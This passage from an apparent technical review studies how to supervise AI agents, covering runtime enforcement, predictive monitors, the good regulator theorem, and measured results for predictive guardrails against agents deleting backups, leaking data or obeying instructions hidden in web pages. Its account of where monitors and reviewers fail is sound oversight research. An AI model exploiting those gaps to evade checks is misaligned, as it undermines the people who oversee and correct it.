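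A longer window makes the optimistic supervisor stricter and the conservative one more lenient. In the simplest problems, where the system doesn't have to reach any particular goal, both become as good as a supervisor with complete knowledge once the window is two steps longer than the longest possible run of uncontrollable events. If such runs can go on forever, no window is long enough. The airspace problem is harder because the aircraft have to reach a destination. Moulton and colleagues calculate that an optimistic supervisor should look 29 events ahead. They found no sufficient window for a conservative one until they changed the model to count every safe state as an acceptable place to stop, which made a window of 33 events sufficient.

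Chung and colleagues intended lookahead supervision for systems that change over time as well as for very large ones. A supervisor computed in advance is out of date as soon as another aircraft arrives, while a lookahead supervisor includes the new aircraft in its next tree. When the model is incomplete or changing, Ben Hadj-Alouane, Lafortune and Lin (1996) likewise recommend computing decisions as they are needed, in *Centralized and Distributed Algorithms for On-Line Synthesis of Maximal Control Policies*. Computing decisions this way helps only with changes that somebody has entered into the model. If an update gives the agent on the servers a new tool and nobody adds it to the model, every tree will lack the branches where the agent uses it.

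Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues also deal with events that the supervisor can't see, in which case there may be no single best supervisor. One might allow the agent to delete files but not move them, while another might do the reverse, and somebody has to decide whether deleting or moving matters more. According to Ramadge and Wonham, a best solution can also fail to exist when messages between the supervisor and the system arrive late.

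All these trees record what could happen but not how likely it is. Winacott (2012), in *Limited Lookahead Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, adds the probability of each event and tries the method on a simulated disease outbreak. A tree that included probabilities for the learner's own actions would contain a policy model.

### What a monitor can enforce

Software security researchers have studied the closely related question of which rules a monitor can impose on an untrusted program. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes three jobs for a monitor. Runtime verification only reports a violation, runtime adaptation changes the system afterwards to limit the consequences, and runtime enforcement prevents the violation by blocking the program's actions or adding others.

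The weakest enforcer can only allow an action or permanently stop the program, and it has no information about what the program might do later. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, report Schneider's result that such an enforcer can enforce exactly the *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and can't be remedied by anything that happens later. "Never delete the last backup" is a safety property, but "Every failed backup eventually runs again" is not, because it is never too late to rerun a backup. Stopping the agent also wouldn't make the backup run.

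A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce more rules. For instance, it could hold a deletion until the agent has made a new copy, then release both. But the monitor has to report the deletion to the agent as already done, which works only if nothing outside the system needs to respond to the action. In an example Khoury and Hallé quote, a monitor can't withhold an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no real reply can come until the email is sent.

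They therefore sort actions into those the monitor can both block and add, those it can only block, those it can only add, and those it can only watch. On the servers, a monitor can block a public post and delay the agent, but it can only watch customers fill the disk. Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can stop every action. If the monitor can only watch the harmful action, it has to intervene earlier, so it needs some idea of what is coming.

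A supervisor may need a model only of the world, not of the learner. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car whose faulty cruise control keeps accelerating towards the vehicle in front. A supervisor, called the enforcer, has to keep the gap above 10 metres. It delays one command to accelerate and blocks another. It also adds its own commands between the controller's actions. About 10.7 seconds into the run, for example, it calculates from the equations of motion that the car is about to get too close, and commands it to slow down. The enforcer has no model of the faulty controller, which it can always overrule.

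### Verdicts before the event

A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it has a model of the system it monitors. After each event, it checks every future that the model still permits. If all of them break the rule, or all of them satisfy it, the monitor can report that verdict at once. Otherwise it has to wait.

Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, tested this on a simulated rover that inspects five points in a nuclear waste store. The rover continues if the radiation reading is green, but must return to the entrance and abort the mission if it is orange or red. Their monitor first checks that the model allows each event, and then uses the model to predict future events.

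After a red reading, the monitor detected at event 9 that the rover could no longer complete its mission. Without prediction, this would have become clear at event 11, when the rover aborted. On a normal mission, the monitor detected at event 17 that the rover had inspected every point, but it could not confirm completion until the mission ended at event 25.

For oversight, the most important case is a rover that disobeys. When the rover carried on after a red reading, the monitor rejected the illegal move as it happened, at event 10, and gave no advance warning. This is because the monitor's model describes how a correctly working rover behaves, which makes it partly a policy model in this report's terms, and its forecasts hold only while the rover behaves that way. The test shows that such a monitor can predict the consequences of good behaviour, but it provides no evidence that a monitor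 can predict bad behaviour, and Ferrando and colleagues do not claim that it can.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the monitor on artificial examples in which one event settles everything that follows. Prediction let it reach a verdict two events earlier when one forced step remained before the outcome, and 21 events earlier when twenty remained. The design of the examples makes this result almost inevitable, but it does show that prediction is useful in systems whose outcome is settled long before the harm occurs. Computing time rises steeply with the size of the model. The monitor needed about 0.3 milliseconds per event with a model of 10 states, and about 0.7 seconds with 200 states, after more than six minutes of preparation. Ferrando and colleagues think that a faster program could replace the slow part. Still, a model of a company's servers would need far more than 200 states, and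 nobody writes out a complete specification of a language-model agent's behaviour, although a program can estimate a rough one from records of past runs.

### Harm in small steps

A series of harmless-looking actions does not by itself require the supervisor to predict anything. Suppose the company has three good backups. Deleting any one of them is harmless, so a check that judges each command separately will allow all three deletions, but a check that counts the remaining copies will refuse the third. Gu and Zhu use the same idea to stop an agent from using one approval twice. A note that merely says "approved" would still be there for the second attempt. In their record, each deployment uses up an approval, so there can never be more deployments than approvals.

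Counting works because the supervisor can refuse the last step. Suppose instead that the agent asks for a temporary password that gives it direct access to the storage system. It may need the password to repair a damaged index, but it could also use it to delete every backup, and those commands would not pass through the checking program. The supervisor has to decide at the time of the request, and whether it is safe to agree depends on what the agent will do with the password. The supervisor can refuse without predicting, which leaves the index damaged, or it can use a policy model to predict what the agent will do. Where practical, it is better to issue a password that doesn't permit deletions.

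### More actions than anyone can review

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and engineers have time to review 500. If they pick at random, each dangerous action has a 5 percent chance of being reviewed. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. They could block every action they haven't reviewed, but that would stop 95 percent of the agent's work.

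The engineers can do much better by choosing which actions to review. If a program ranks the actions by risk and eight of the ten dangerous ones are in the top 500, engineers who review those 500 will see eight. The program can assess each command after the agent proposes it, using only a world model to estimate what the command would do. So a shortage of reviewers is not in itself a reason to predict what the agent will do.

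Engineers need to predict what an AI system will do when they have to choose what to monitor before there is any behavior to observe. If one engineer has to watch twenty agents overnight and can follow only two, it helps to know which two are most likely to attempt something dangerous. If risky commands can wait until morning, an automatic check that holds them would remove the need for this prediction.

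### When the review is slower than the harm

The case for a policy model is clearest when the supervisor's response is delayed. Suppose that a person reviews what the agent on the servers is doing, and the agent takes four more actions before the person reaches a verdict, so the delay is D = 4 actions. Let R(x) be the fewest actions the agent would need to make a loss final from state x.

If R(x) is greater than D, the agent can keep working during the review, because the verdict will arrive in time whatever the agent does. But the agent could make a deletion final in three actions, by switching off deletion protection, deleting the volume and emptying the recycle bin. If it does this from a state where R(x) = 3, the reviewer's objection comes one action too late.

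A worst-case supervisor must therefore pause the agent in every state where R(x) is 4 or less, and let it continue only when the review is complete. To find these states, the supervisor needs a world model and a list of the agent's permitted commands, but it doesn't need to know whether the agent is inclined to delete the volume. Since three ordinary commands are enough, the supervisor may pause the agent for much of the day.

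The company might be able to make the pauses unnecessary. If the recycle bin kept everything for 48 hours, as Railway now does with deletions, R(x) would be far larger than D for this kind of loss. Faster reviews would also work if the verdict came within two actions.

If neither is possible, the company has to weigh the pauses against the risk. Suppose each pause costs 5 in lost work, the loss of the backup costs 10,000, and a pause always prevents the loss. Let p be the probability that the agent will make the loss final before the review ends. Pausing is worthwhile when

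p × 10,000 > 5,

so when p is above 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A policy model is worth using once it can tell on which side of this line the agent is.

An invented example shows how much a supervisor can gain from prediction. Suppose the agent enters 1,000 such states in a month. In 950 of them it is doing routine work, and p is one in 100,000. In the other 50 it is short of disk space and looking for things to delete, and p is one in 100. Pausing every time leads to a loss of 5,000. Never pausing leads to about the same expected loss, 5,095, with 95 from the routine states and 5,000 from the others. A supervisor that can tell the two situations apart pauses only 50 times. Its expected total loss is 345, with 250 from the pauses and 95 from the routine states.

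Whether the supervisor can safely skip a pause depends on how accurate the model is near the 0.0005 line. If its estimate of p may be wrong by 0.0002 in either direction, the supervisor can safely skip a pause only when the estimate is below 0.0003. If the error may be larger than 0.0005, the true probability could be above the line even when the estimate is zero, so the supervisor has to pause every time, as under the worst-case rule. Even a model that is right 99 percent of the time may be of no use for this decision.

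Such accuracy takes a lot of evidence. If the agent has passed through n comparable states and never deleted a backup, an observer can be 95 percent confident that p is below roughly 3/n. To show that p is below 0.0005, the company needs about 6,000 such states without a deletion. Observations from 6,000 states with ample disk space would provide little evidence about what the agent does when the disk is full, because the states aren't comparable.

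The threshold for pausing also depends on the reviewer's reliability. If a pause prevents only a fraction q of the losses, the threshold rises to 5/(10,000q). The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. With reviewers like that, pausing is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.0037, more than seven times the original threshold. The worst-case rule then no longer protects the backup, because most of the dangerous commands would get through review.

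A supervisor needs better forecasts when the possible loss is larger. If losing the backup would cost a million, the threshold falls to 0.000005, and the company would need to observe about 600,000 comparable states without a loss to show that the agent's probability of causing one is below it. An update to the agent before then could make the earlier observations worthless.

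## Does every good supervisor have to contain a model?

A safety filter can use a model of the world to protect a machine, without any model of the learner's policy. A famous claim from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to rule this out. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that modelling is a necessary part of regulation, though they proved something much weaker. If their conclusion is right and the system includes the learner, a supervisor with no model of the learner can't be a good one. Other works have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, often as if its title were the theorem.

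### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their set-up has four parts. *Disturbances*, D, act on the *system*, S, and push things off course. The *regulator*, R, responds, and R and S together produce an *outcome*, Z = ψ(R, S), where ψ is a fixed rule. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. D includes the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, S is the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss.

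They measure success by the *entropy* of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower entropy.

Suppose a heating and cooling unit faces cold, mild or hot weather, each a third of the time. Heating on cold days, cooling on hot days and doing nothing on mild days all bring the room to 20°C. If the unit instead tosses a coin on mild days and heats the room to 25°C when it lands heads, the room ends up at 20°C with probability 5/6 and 25°C with probability 1/6, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. If the unit always does nothing on mild days, the entropy falls to zero.

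The proof generalises this step. Suppose a regulator in some state chooses at random between two responses with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the response whose outcome is more likely makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator might give in one state must therefore lead to the same outcome.

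A regulator could still choose at random between two heaters that both bring the room to 20°C. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex and remove it by picking one response for each state, which leaves a function h with R = h(S). The theorem is therefore that the simplest optimal regulators respond as a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, so the "every" in their title is wrong even by their own definition.

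### Why a thermostat doesn't have to forecast

For the heating and cooling unit, h is a table with three rows: heat when it is cold, cool when it is hot, and otherwise do nothing. The table doesn't predict tomorrow's weather or how quickly the room will warm up. An engineer may have used a forecasting model to write it, but the unit works without one.

A thermostat doesn't measure the weather. It switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and it would work just as well with a heater twice as powerful. Conant and Ashby call this *error-controlled* regulation and consider it inferior because it acts only after the temperature has gone wrong. They prefer regulators that respond to the cause of the error. For example, a cow's body starts producing more heat when icy air blows past it, before its blood has cooled. This is a good argument for early warning,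 but the cow is responding to cold air that has already reached its skin.

The function h can also be trivial. If the unit always cools at full power and the room always ends up at 5°C, the entropy is zero and the response is a constant function of the weather. By this standard, a supervisor that keeps an AI agent permanently switched off is a model of the agent. The entropy criterion also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so a supervisor under which the company always loses its last backup would get a perfect score.

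### Wentworth's repair

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit blog posts by John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with pointing out that Conant and Ashby's original paper doesn't prove the claim in its title. Baez, a mathematician, complained that the paper never clearly states its hypotheses and conclusion, and worked out his own version based on his guess at what the theorem was. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the proof lets the regulator see the system S directly, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) also describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

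Wentworth also proved a better theorem, in which the regulator gets incomplete information in two stages. It first receives data X, which reveal something about S, and keeps only a summary M. Later it receives Y, which determines the task, and must choose R using only M and Y. It maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy, so a reliably bad outcome no longer counts as success.

Suppose a supervisor inspects the company's storage system in the evening, estimates a probability q that a certain volume holds the last good backup, and leaves itself a note for the morning. In the morning, somebody asks to delete the volume. Deleting it would save an amount v, and losing the last backup would cost 10,000, so the supervisor should agree if v is more than 10,000q. If v is always 5, the note only has to record whether q is below 0.0005, but if v could be any amount, the note has to record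 q itself. For example, the supervisor should grant a request worth 150 if q is 0.01 and refuse it if q is 0.02, so it would get one of these cases wrong if its note did not distinguish them.

The general proof works the same way. If two sets of data give the same probabilities for S, the best strategy is the same for both, and a summary with no unnecessary information will also be the same for both. If the probabilities differ, and at least one possible task then requires a different response, the summaries must differ too. M therefore corresponds exactly to P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data. This is a model in the ordinary sense, because it contains what the data show about the system.

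The theorem requires strong conditions. The regulator must be optimal, its summary must be as small as possible, and its future tasks must be varied enough that every difference in the probabilities matters. A program with one fixed rule about backups doesn't face such varied tasks, so a one-word note may be enough.

### A model in the eye of the observer

Virgo and colleagues drop the requirement that the regulator be optimal or simple. Their regulator only has to keep things within a "good set", such as all the situations in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. For a regulator to qualify, the good set must contain some collection of joint states of the regulator and its environment that the two never leave once they are in it.

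Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 20°C and off above 24°C, and the room warms or cools by half a degree per step. An observer can interpret the thermostat as "believing" that the room is between 19 and 24°C whenever the heater is on, and between 20 and 25°C whenever it is off. If this belief is true at the start, it will be true at every later step, and it changes consistently as new temperature readings arrive. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator, in their sense, in this way.

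The result covers so many cases because the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so any belief an observer attributes to it can never change, whereas a detective's beliefs would change with each clue. They stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator, and that another observer might choose a different one. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical lesson that designers should always start by building a model.

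A supervisor's environment includes the learner. If a car's safety filter works no matter what the learner proposes, an observer can interpret the filter as believing that the car can still stop and that the learner could be in any state. This interpretation satisfies the theorem but doesn't help predict what the learner will do.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham proved in the 1970s for linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states the general idea that a system that adapts to a class of outside signals must contain a part that can generate those signals. It adds that the principle needs a further condition, because a system that always outputs zero contains no such part. Francis and Wonham's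 condition is robustness, meaning that the controller must still work if the machine it controls is slightly different.

Suppose a draught takes a steady 1,000 watts of heat out of a room, and a controller supplies 500 watts for each degree the room is below its target temperature. The room settles two degrees below the target, where the controller supplies the 1,000 watts being lost. A better controller, called an *integrator*, keeps increasing the heat while the room is too cold and reducing it while the room is too warm. The heating then holds steady only when the error is zero, and the controller supplies the 1,000 watts from a stored value. That stored value is the internal model, because a controller that can hold a constant can reproduce a constant disturbance. For a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator instead, as Ruffini (2025) explains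 in *The Algorithmic Regulator*.

The principle doesn't require a model of the room beyond what it takes to keep the temperature stable. It also applies only to perfect regulation. Ruffini observes that an on/off thermostat lacks the necessary internal model by this standard, because it lets the temperature drift between two limits. Ruffini's own theorem uses a looser definition, by which a regulator contains a model if knowing the regulator lets us describe the world more briefly, and the same thermostat meets that definition.

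Wonham and others later extended the principle to systems that need not be linear. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) describe this version's assumptions in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. The environment has to run by itself, unaffected by the controller. The controller has to bring the whole system into its target states and keep it there. While the system is in those states, the controller also has to run by itself, without responding to anything outside it. Baltieri and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since a controller that keeps correcting for noise violates it. To show that the controller models the environment in particular, the theorem also assumes that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They find this assumption hard to justify.

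Given these strong assumptions, the conclusion is not very surprising. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay, summarises it as saying that if two systems evolve together and one runs autonomously, they match at some level of detail. A controller that keeps a changing system on target without observing it must already be changing in step with it.

An AI agent is unlikely to meet even the first assumption. Turning on the heater does not change the draught, but an agent may respond to a refusal by trying a different command. The supervisor then affects the behaviour it would have to reproduce.

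### Agents that can do many things

There is better evidence that models are necessary for agents that can achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one can work out how such an agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. Suppose restarting a server fails with an unknown probability P. A researcher lets the agent choose between two goals, either at most k failures in n restart attempts or more than k, and the agent's first action shows which it is pursuing. A competent agent will tend to pursue the likelier goal. By varying k, the researcher can find the value at which the agent switches goals, which is close to nP.

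The error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is now the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. If P is 50 percent, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover such a model from the choices of an agent that is only known to be good at goals one step away. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

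These theorems may well apply to a capable learner, but they don't apply to a supervisor with a single job. A program that refuses to delete the last backup doesn't have to be good at anything else. The theorems also assume that the environment's probabilities stay the same, which is not true of an environment that contains a changing learner.

### Must a supervisor predict the learner's choices?

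None of these theorems shows that it must. What they do imply depends on whether the supervisor decides before or after the learner does.

If a checking program sees each of an agent's commands before the command runs, the command is part of the state S to which the program responds. The program can then satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem with a fixed table of what to allow and what to refuse, and it doesn't need to predict the agent's commands.

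In the earlier example of the temporary password, the agent instead asks for direct access to the storage system. Wentworth's theorem applies here if S stands for how the agent would use the password, but Conant and Ashby's doesn't, because the supervisor can't yet see what the agent will do. If such requests vary widely in their benefits and risks, a supervisor that always makes the best possible trade-off needs the probability of a disastrous deletion, and therefore needs a policy model. Wentworth's theorem doesn't cover a supervisor that refuses every request.

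Conant and Ashby add that when the statistics of a system change slowly, the best regulator has to change with them. If an update makes the agent more likely to delete things, giving it a password that was safe to give last month could be a mistake. The checking program's table would still be correct, as long as the commands still do the same things.

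## How do predictive guardrails for AI agents work, and do they make agents safer?

A supervisor that must decide before it knows what the learner will do may need to predict the learner's behavior. Since 2025, several research groups have built programs that make such predictions for AI agents. A *predictive guardrail* estimates the risk of harm later in a run, whereas a *reactive guardrail* judges only whether the current action is acceptable.

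*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm it is meant to prevent. An agent setting up a software project finds that the computer has the wrong version of Python, so it changes the version that the operating system uses. The project now runs, and the change looks like a harmless upgrade. But other programs relied on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the whole operating system.

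There are two main ways to forecast such harm. One is to record many runs of the agent and count how often each situation led to harm, which models the agent and its environment together. The other is to ask a language model what a proposed action would lead to, which mostly models the environment.

### ProbGuard: counting what happened in earlier runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. In this system, first called Pro2Guard, an expert begins by choosing true-or-false statements, or *predicates*, about the situation. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are that the stove is on, that the robot is in the kitchen, and that it has been away for at least ten minutes. The expert rules out any of the eight combinations that are impossible. Each remaining combination is a state,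 and the expert marks the unsafe one.

The robot then performs its tasks many times while a program counts the moves between states. In Wang and colleagues' example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps, and 31 of those were followed by the state with the stove on. The estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17 percent. A short record may miss a rare move, so the program can add one to the count of every move the expert considers possible.

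The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. The program uses the chain to calculate, for each of the other states, the probability of never reaching the unsafe state. While the robot is working, the guardrail looks up the probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold, θ. It can stop the robot or add a warning to the robot's prompt that includes the rule, the current state and the evidence. After a warning, the robot still chooses its own action.

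As in the formula for losing the backup, the probability of each move combines the learner's choices with their effects. The recorded counts give only the combined probability, so we can't tell from them whether the stove stays on because the robot forgets it or because the switch is faulty. Wang and colleagues describe their method as independent of the agent's policy because it works without access to how the agent chooses. But the numbers still depend on that policy, so a different robot in the same kitchen would need new recordings, and the same robot might need them after an update.

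### A chain small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an agent on the company's servers is either "working" or in a "risky" state, in which it has switched off deletion protection. Each run ends when the agent finishes safely or does harm. The invented probabilities for the next step are:

| Present state | Finish | Working | Risky | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Risky | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

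Let w be the chance of finishing without harm from "working", and r the chance from "risky". Each is the average of the chances after the next step, so

w = 0.2 + 0.7w + 0.1r,

r = 0.6w + 0.3r.

The second equation gives r = 6w/7. Putting this into the first gives w = 0.93 and r = 0.80. With a threshold of 0.9, the guardrail intervenes only in "risky". With 0.95 it would intervene at the first step of every run, and with 0.75 it would never intervene.

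At 0.9, the alarm comes before every harmful outcome, because a run can reach "harm" only through "risky". But one run in three enters "risky" at some point, and four out of five of those would have ended safely, so most alarms are false even though the chain is exactly right.

In practice, the company has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of runs. If it records 30 runs of this agent, there is about a 13 percent chance that none ends in harm, and the raw counts would then make "risky" look perfectly safe. Adding one to each count helps, but with typical counts from 30 harmless runs, the estimate for "risky" is still just above 0.90 instead of the true 0.80, so the alarm never sounds.

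### How ProbGuard performed

Wang and colleagues tested their system on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model. They built the chain for each task from 30 recorded runs. Without a guardrail, 40.63 percent of runs were unsafe and the agent completed the task in 59.38 percent. With warnings and a threshold of 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 14.07 percent, but completed tasks also fell, to 47.74 percent.

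When ProbGuard stopped the agent instead of warning it, unsafe runs fell by 94 percent, to 2.60 percent of runs, but completed runs fell by 82 percent, to 10.42 percent. A guardrail that stopped runs at random would cut both by the same proportion, so ProbGuard was only slightly more selective than chance at this threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, unsafe runs fell by 47 percent and completed runs by 31 percent.

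Warnings were far more selective, with cuts of 65 and 20 percent. Some of that benefit may come from reminding the agent of the rule, however accurate the forecast is, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the forecast.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules. At a threshold of 0.3, the guardrail raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave a warning before every violation in seven dangerous scenarios. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios and was under a second in three of them. Since the check takes about a tenth of a second, the shortest warning would have come too late. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100 percent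 at that threshold, so the early warning isn't evidence of better prediction.

The method has a formal guarantee, but the experiments did not meet its conditions. The driving chains needed between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs each for the estimated chance of staying safe to be within 0.1 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. Wang and colleagues used 30 per scenario to test whether the warnings were useful with a realistic amount of data, and they acknowledge the shortfall.

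More runs would not correct a poor choice of predicates. In the stove example, the predicates show only whether the robot has been away for ten minutes, so a robot that left one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, and the chain assigns both the same risk. An expert could add predicates for two, four and six minutes, but the extra states would require more data.

Wang and colleagues also recorded the agent only before deployment. The chain isn't updated during use, so it still describes the agent as it was when they recorded it.

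### Does the chain add anything to knowing the task?

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a similar chain to predict when an agent will leak data or otherwise break a safety rule. Its five states are risk levels from "safe" to "violated". The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. The first two can never fall, because the agent can't undo having read data or used a tool.

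This chain has no "finished" state, so every run reaches a violation if it continues long enough. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore calculate the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps. The small chain also lacks a "finished" state if the agent starts a new task whenever it finishes one. "Working" then leads back to itself with probability 0.9, and harm is eventually certain, but the chance of harm within five steps is only about 5 percent from "working" and 17 percent from "risky".

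The researchers recorded 357 runs of an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks, and fitted a separate chain to each of four types of task. In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8 percent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2 percent of safe runs.

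The type of task could account for nearly all of this success. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every run of the first two types, before the agent had done anything, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97 percent) and raised false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). Those rates are practically the same as the monitor's.

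The labels also exaggerate the danger of communication tasks because they depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it sent. An agent that read customer records and emailed a properly anonymised summary could still count as having leaked data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate.

### SafePred: asking a language model what will happen

SafePred, built by Chen and colleagues, doesn't need recordings of the agent. Before the task starts, a language model converts written safety policies into a list of rules and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.

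Each time the agent proposes an action, a second language model, the predictor, receives the proposal along with the task, the rules, the agent's current plan, its most recent steps and a text description of the screen. The predictor first describes what the action will change on the screen, then the longer-term effects, such as whether the action will block a later step or do something irreversible. Chen and colleagues ask for the longer-term effects directly instead of simulating the future one screen at a time, because they consider long simulations unreliable.

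The predictor then lists the rules these consequences would break, which leads to a risk score. If the score is 0.7 or less, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

In one test, the agent had to write a script that makes a folder read-only and try it out. It proposed running the script with administrator rights, which would bring up a password prompt. The predictor forecast that the agent would then type the literal word "password", and gave the action a score of 0.8. After receiving the explanation, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user. SafePred does some policy modelling, since it forecast the agent's next choice here, but most of its output concerns the effects of actions.

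The score covers both dangerous and useless actions. An agent that was about to email a stranger because a document contained hidden instructions to do so received 0.8. An agent that kept reopening the same bookmark dialog received the same score, because repeating a useless click breaks the rule that every action must serve the task. This may be one reason SafePred improved task completion as well as safety.

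Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the predictor. On OS-Harm, a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, compliance (the share of tasks without a policy violation) rose from 87 to 99 percent, and the success rate rose from 22 to 35 percent. On WASP, where web pages contain malicious instructions, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent and success from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. A reactive guardrail using the same model reached about 93 percent compliance on both, so about half of the compliance gain on OS-Harm and most of it on WASP didn't require prediction.

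The results depended heavily on the quality of the predictor. With a much smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained to make the predictions, compliance on OS-Harm was 94 percent. Success was 23 percent, barely above the unguarded agent's 22 percent. The larger gain in success with Qwen3-Max may therefore come partly from the advice of a capable second model.

The results provide little evidence on whether SafePred prevents long-term harm, which is what it was built to do. OS-Harm has 44 tasks that Chen and colleagues class as long-term risks. The agent complied with the rules in 93.2 percent of them without SafePred and 100 percent with it, a difference of three tasks. Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks contain too few delayed harms. SafePred also nearly doubled the agent's use of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and tripled the average running time.

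### Cheaper forecasts and trained forecasts

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small neural network. The network summarises the run so far in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates at each step. When the agent proposes an action, the network predicts how the list will change and calculates two risk scores, one for immediate harm and one for danger building up over the run. To train the network to produce the second score, Lin and colleagues labelled the steps shortly before a harmful action as partly risky. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

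The network learned from the SafetyDrift recordings. On new runs from the same collection, it intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7 percent of safe ones. Those percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so the test set may have been that small. The network also receives the task description, so it may have partly learned which tasks tend to end badly. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught between 74 and 77 percent of unsafe runs, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 9.8 to 29.4 percent.

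Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the SafetyDrift recordings. It caught 37.0 percent of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 44.4 percent of the safe ones, far worse than in its developers' own tests. The comparison is not neutral, because Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor on the benchmark they had trained their own system on. Even so, SafePred does not achieve its near-perfect compliance figures in every setting.

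The best evidence that forecasts help comes from *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model, Vanguard, to write a short summary of how a run is likely to continue and then use it to help judge whether the run is safe. Training rewarded summaries partly for matching what happened next and partly for leading to the right verdict.

Across four benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes fell from 39.7 percent without a guardrail to 7.1 percent with Vanguard. Six other defences averaged 23.0 percent. On the benchmark that also measured ordinary work, the agent completed as many tasks with Vanguard as without it.

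When Xiong and colleagues then removed the forecasting, the rate of unsafe outcomes on a benchmark of long computer tasks rose from 7.5 to 21.1 percent. Completion on the benchmark that measured ordinary work fell from 68.0 to 52.6 percent, so the forecasts had also been preventing false alarms. Giving the guardrail the true continuation of each run instead of its own forecast lowered the rate of unsafe outcomes only from 7.5 to 5.3 percent, so in these tests at least, the forecasts were nearly as useful as knowing what would happen.

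Accuracy alone did not make the forecasts useful. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded summaries only for resembling the true continuation, the rate of unsafe outcomes on the long tasks rose to 19.5 percent, and the completion rate for ordinary work fell to 35.1 percent. A summary can match most of what happens next and still omit the event that matters for safety.

### Three levels of prediction

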